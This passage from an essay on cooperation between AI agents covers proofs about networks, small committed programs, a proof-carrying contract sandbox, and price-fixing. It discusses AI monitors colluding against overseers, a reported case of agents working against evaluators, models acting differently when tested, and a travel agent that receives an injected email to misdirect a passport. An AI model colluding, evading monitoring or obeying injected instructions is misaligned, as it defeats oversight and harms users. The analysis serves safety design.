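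The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives further reasons to distrust good results. Small changes in wording can alter what language models do, and their training data probably includes the prisoner's dilemma. Some models may cooperate only because they are not yet good at pursuing goals, and some behave differently when they recognise a test. The foundation suggests testing narrower properties across many tasks, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment when doing so leaves it worse off. This should predict behaviour in new situations better than another test with a well-known game, but it is still a prediction, and the principal can replace the agent afterwards.

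### Why neural networks resist proofs about their behaviour

Unlike the proofs that FairBot looks for, a proof of inference covers only one input, and even that takes an enormous amount of computation. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable has to commit to about 600 billion numbers. But a promise to cooperate with every cooperator has to hold for every message the other agent might send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, too many to check one at a time.

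A short proof needs one reason that covers every case. That reason is easy to find in FairBot because one line of code states the only condition under which it cooperates. A large network has no such line, since its decision comes from billions of weights that training adjusted together, and nobody wrote down what each weight is for. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into how networks work internally will identify features that other agents could reason about, but they acknowledge a wide gap between their small programs and language models.

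### Committing to a small program instead

A model could write a short program that makes the move for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that people and machines can inspect and test such code, and sometimes formally verify it, which they cannot do with a network's weights. Current models can already read simple strategies fairly well. The model that wrote the program can remain private, since its intentions no longer matter once the program is fixed. The other side still needs to know that this program controls the move, but attestation is much more useful for twenty lines of code it can understand than for an opaque network.

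Most real tasks need more judgement than twenty lines of code can express. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) therefore let the model make the decisions but bind it to a small formal contract. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, whose open software both parties attest before signing. Before each tool use, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

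In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so there is no valid proof that the booking meets the contract, and the booking fails. When the agent asks for a rating, the hotel gets a 5, which is below the minimum. The agent then receives an email instructing it to send the passport to a different address, and that attempt fails too. The agency collects its €300 fee only when the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa granted.

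Ciliberto and colleagues prove that these limits hold for any agent, even a malicious one, so a principal gains nothing by swapping the model or rewriting the prompt. These limits seem to me the right place to put the commitment, though relying on them still requires trusting something other than the agent.

The parties still rely on the proof checker, the attested hardware and the descriptions of what each tool does. A contract does not protect anything it leaves out, and the Airlock cannot control what a principal does through other channels. The paper covers only one agent under one contract. Unlike a smart contract, this method can govern bookings and documents as well as assets on a blockchain.

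### Costs to outsiders

So far, cooperation has been good because only the players' payoffs counted. Suppose Row and Column are rival sellers, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. If both keep prices high, each gets 2 instead of 1, but if their customers lose 3 in total as a result, the harm is greater than the sellers' joint gain of 2. Two CliqueBots sustain this price-fixing just as well as an honest exchange, since nothing in their code depends on who else is affected.

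The same applies to AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of agents that had worked together against their evaluators' wishes. Duclaux and colleagues cite this account as a reason to study collusion.

Transparency between such systems can also stop an overseer from getting them to report each other by raising the reward for reporting. Suppose staying silent is cooperation and reporting is defection, with the usual payoffs, and the overseer raises the reward for a lone reporter from 3 to 100. If the systems are CliqueBots that read each other's code, neither gains by switching to reporting. A program rewritten to report no longer matches the other, so the other reports as well, and both get 1 instead of the 2 they get for staying silent. But if each notices a change in the other only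 90 percent of the time, switching to reporting earns an average of 0.1T + 0.9, where T is the lone reporter's reward, so any T above 11 makes reporting worthwhile. An overseer who can't limit what the systems see could instead give each of them a reward of more than 2 when both report, which works even if they read each other perfectly.

### How legible agents should be to one another

The case for legibility is that it would let honest agents make deals they now have to refuse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that regulators and security teams could also audit the same readable programs. A price-fixing rule written in plain code is easier to find than one encoded in a network's weights.

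However, transparency helps agents enforce bad agreements as well as good ones, and an agent that reveals too much is easier to exploit. Overseers may also be slower than the agents to read what the agents show each other. Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer can choose, but their evidence that it raises cooperation comes from eight small programs, so it gives little guidance on how much is too much for a language model to reveal.

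A designer can choose differently for different systems. Trading agents could show each other and the regulator the short program or contract that governs a deal, and keep their weights and prompts private. A system that monitors another could reveal nothing to it. But if the two run on the same model, each already has a good deal of information about how the other decides, even if their code is hidden. Using unrelated models would remove some of that information.
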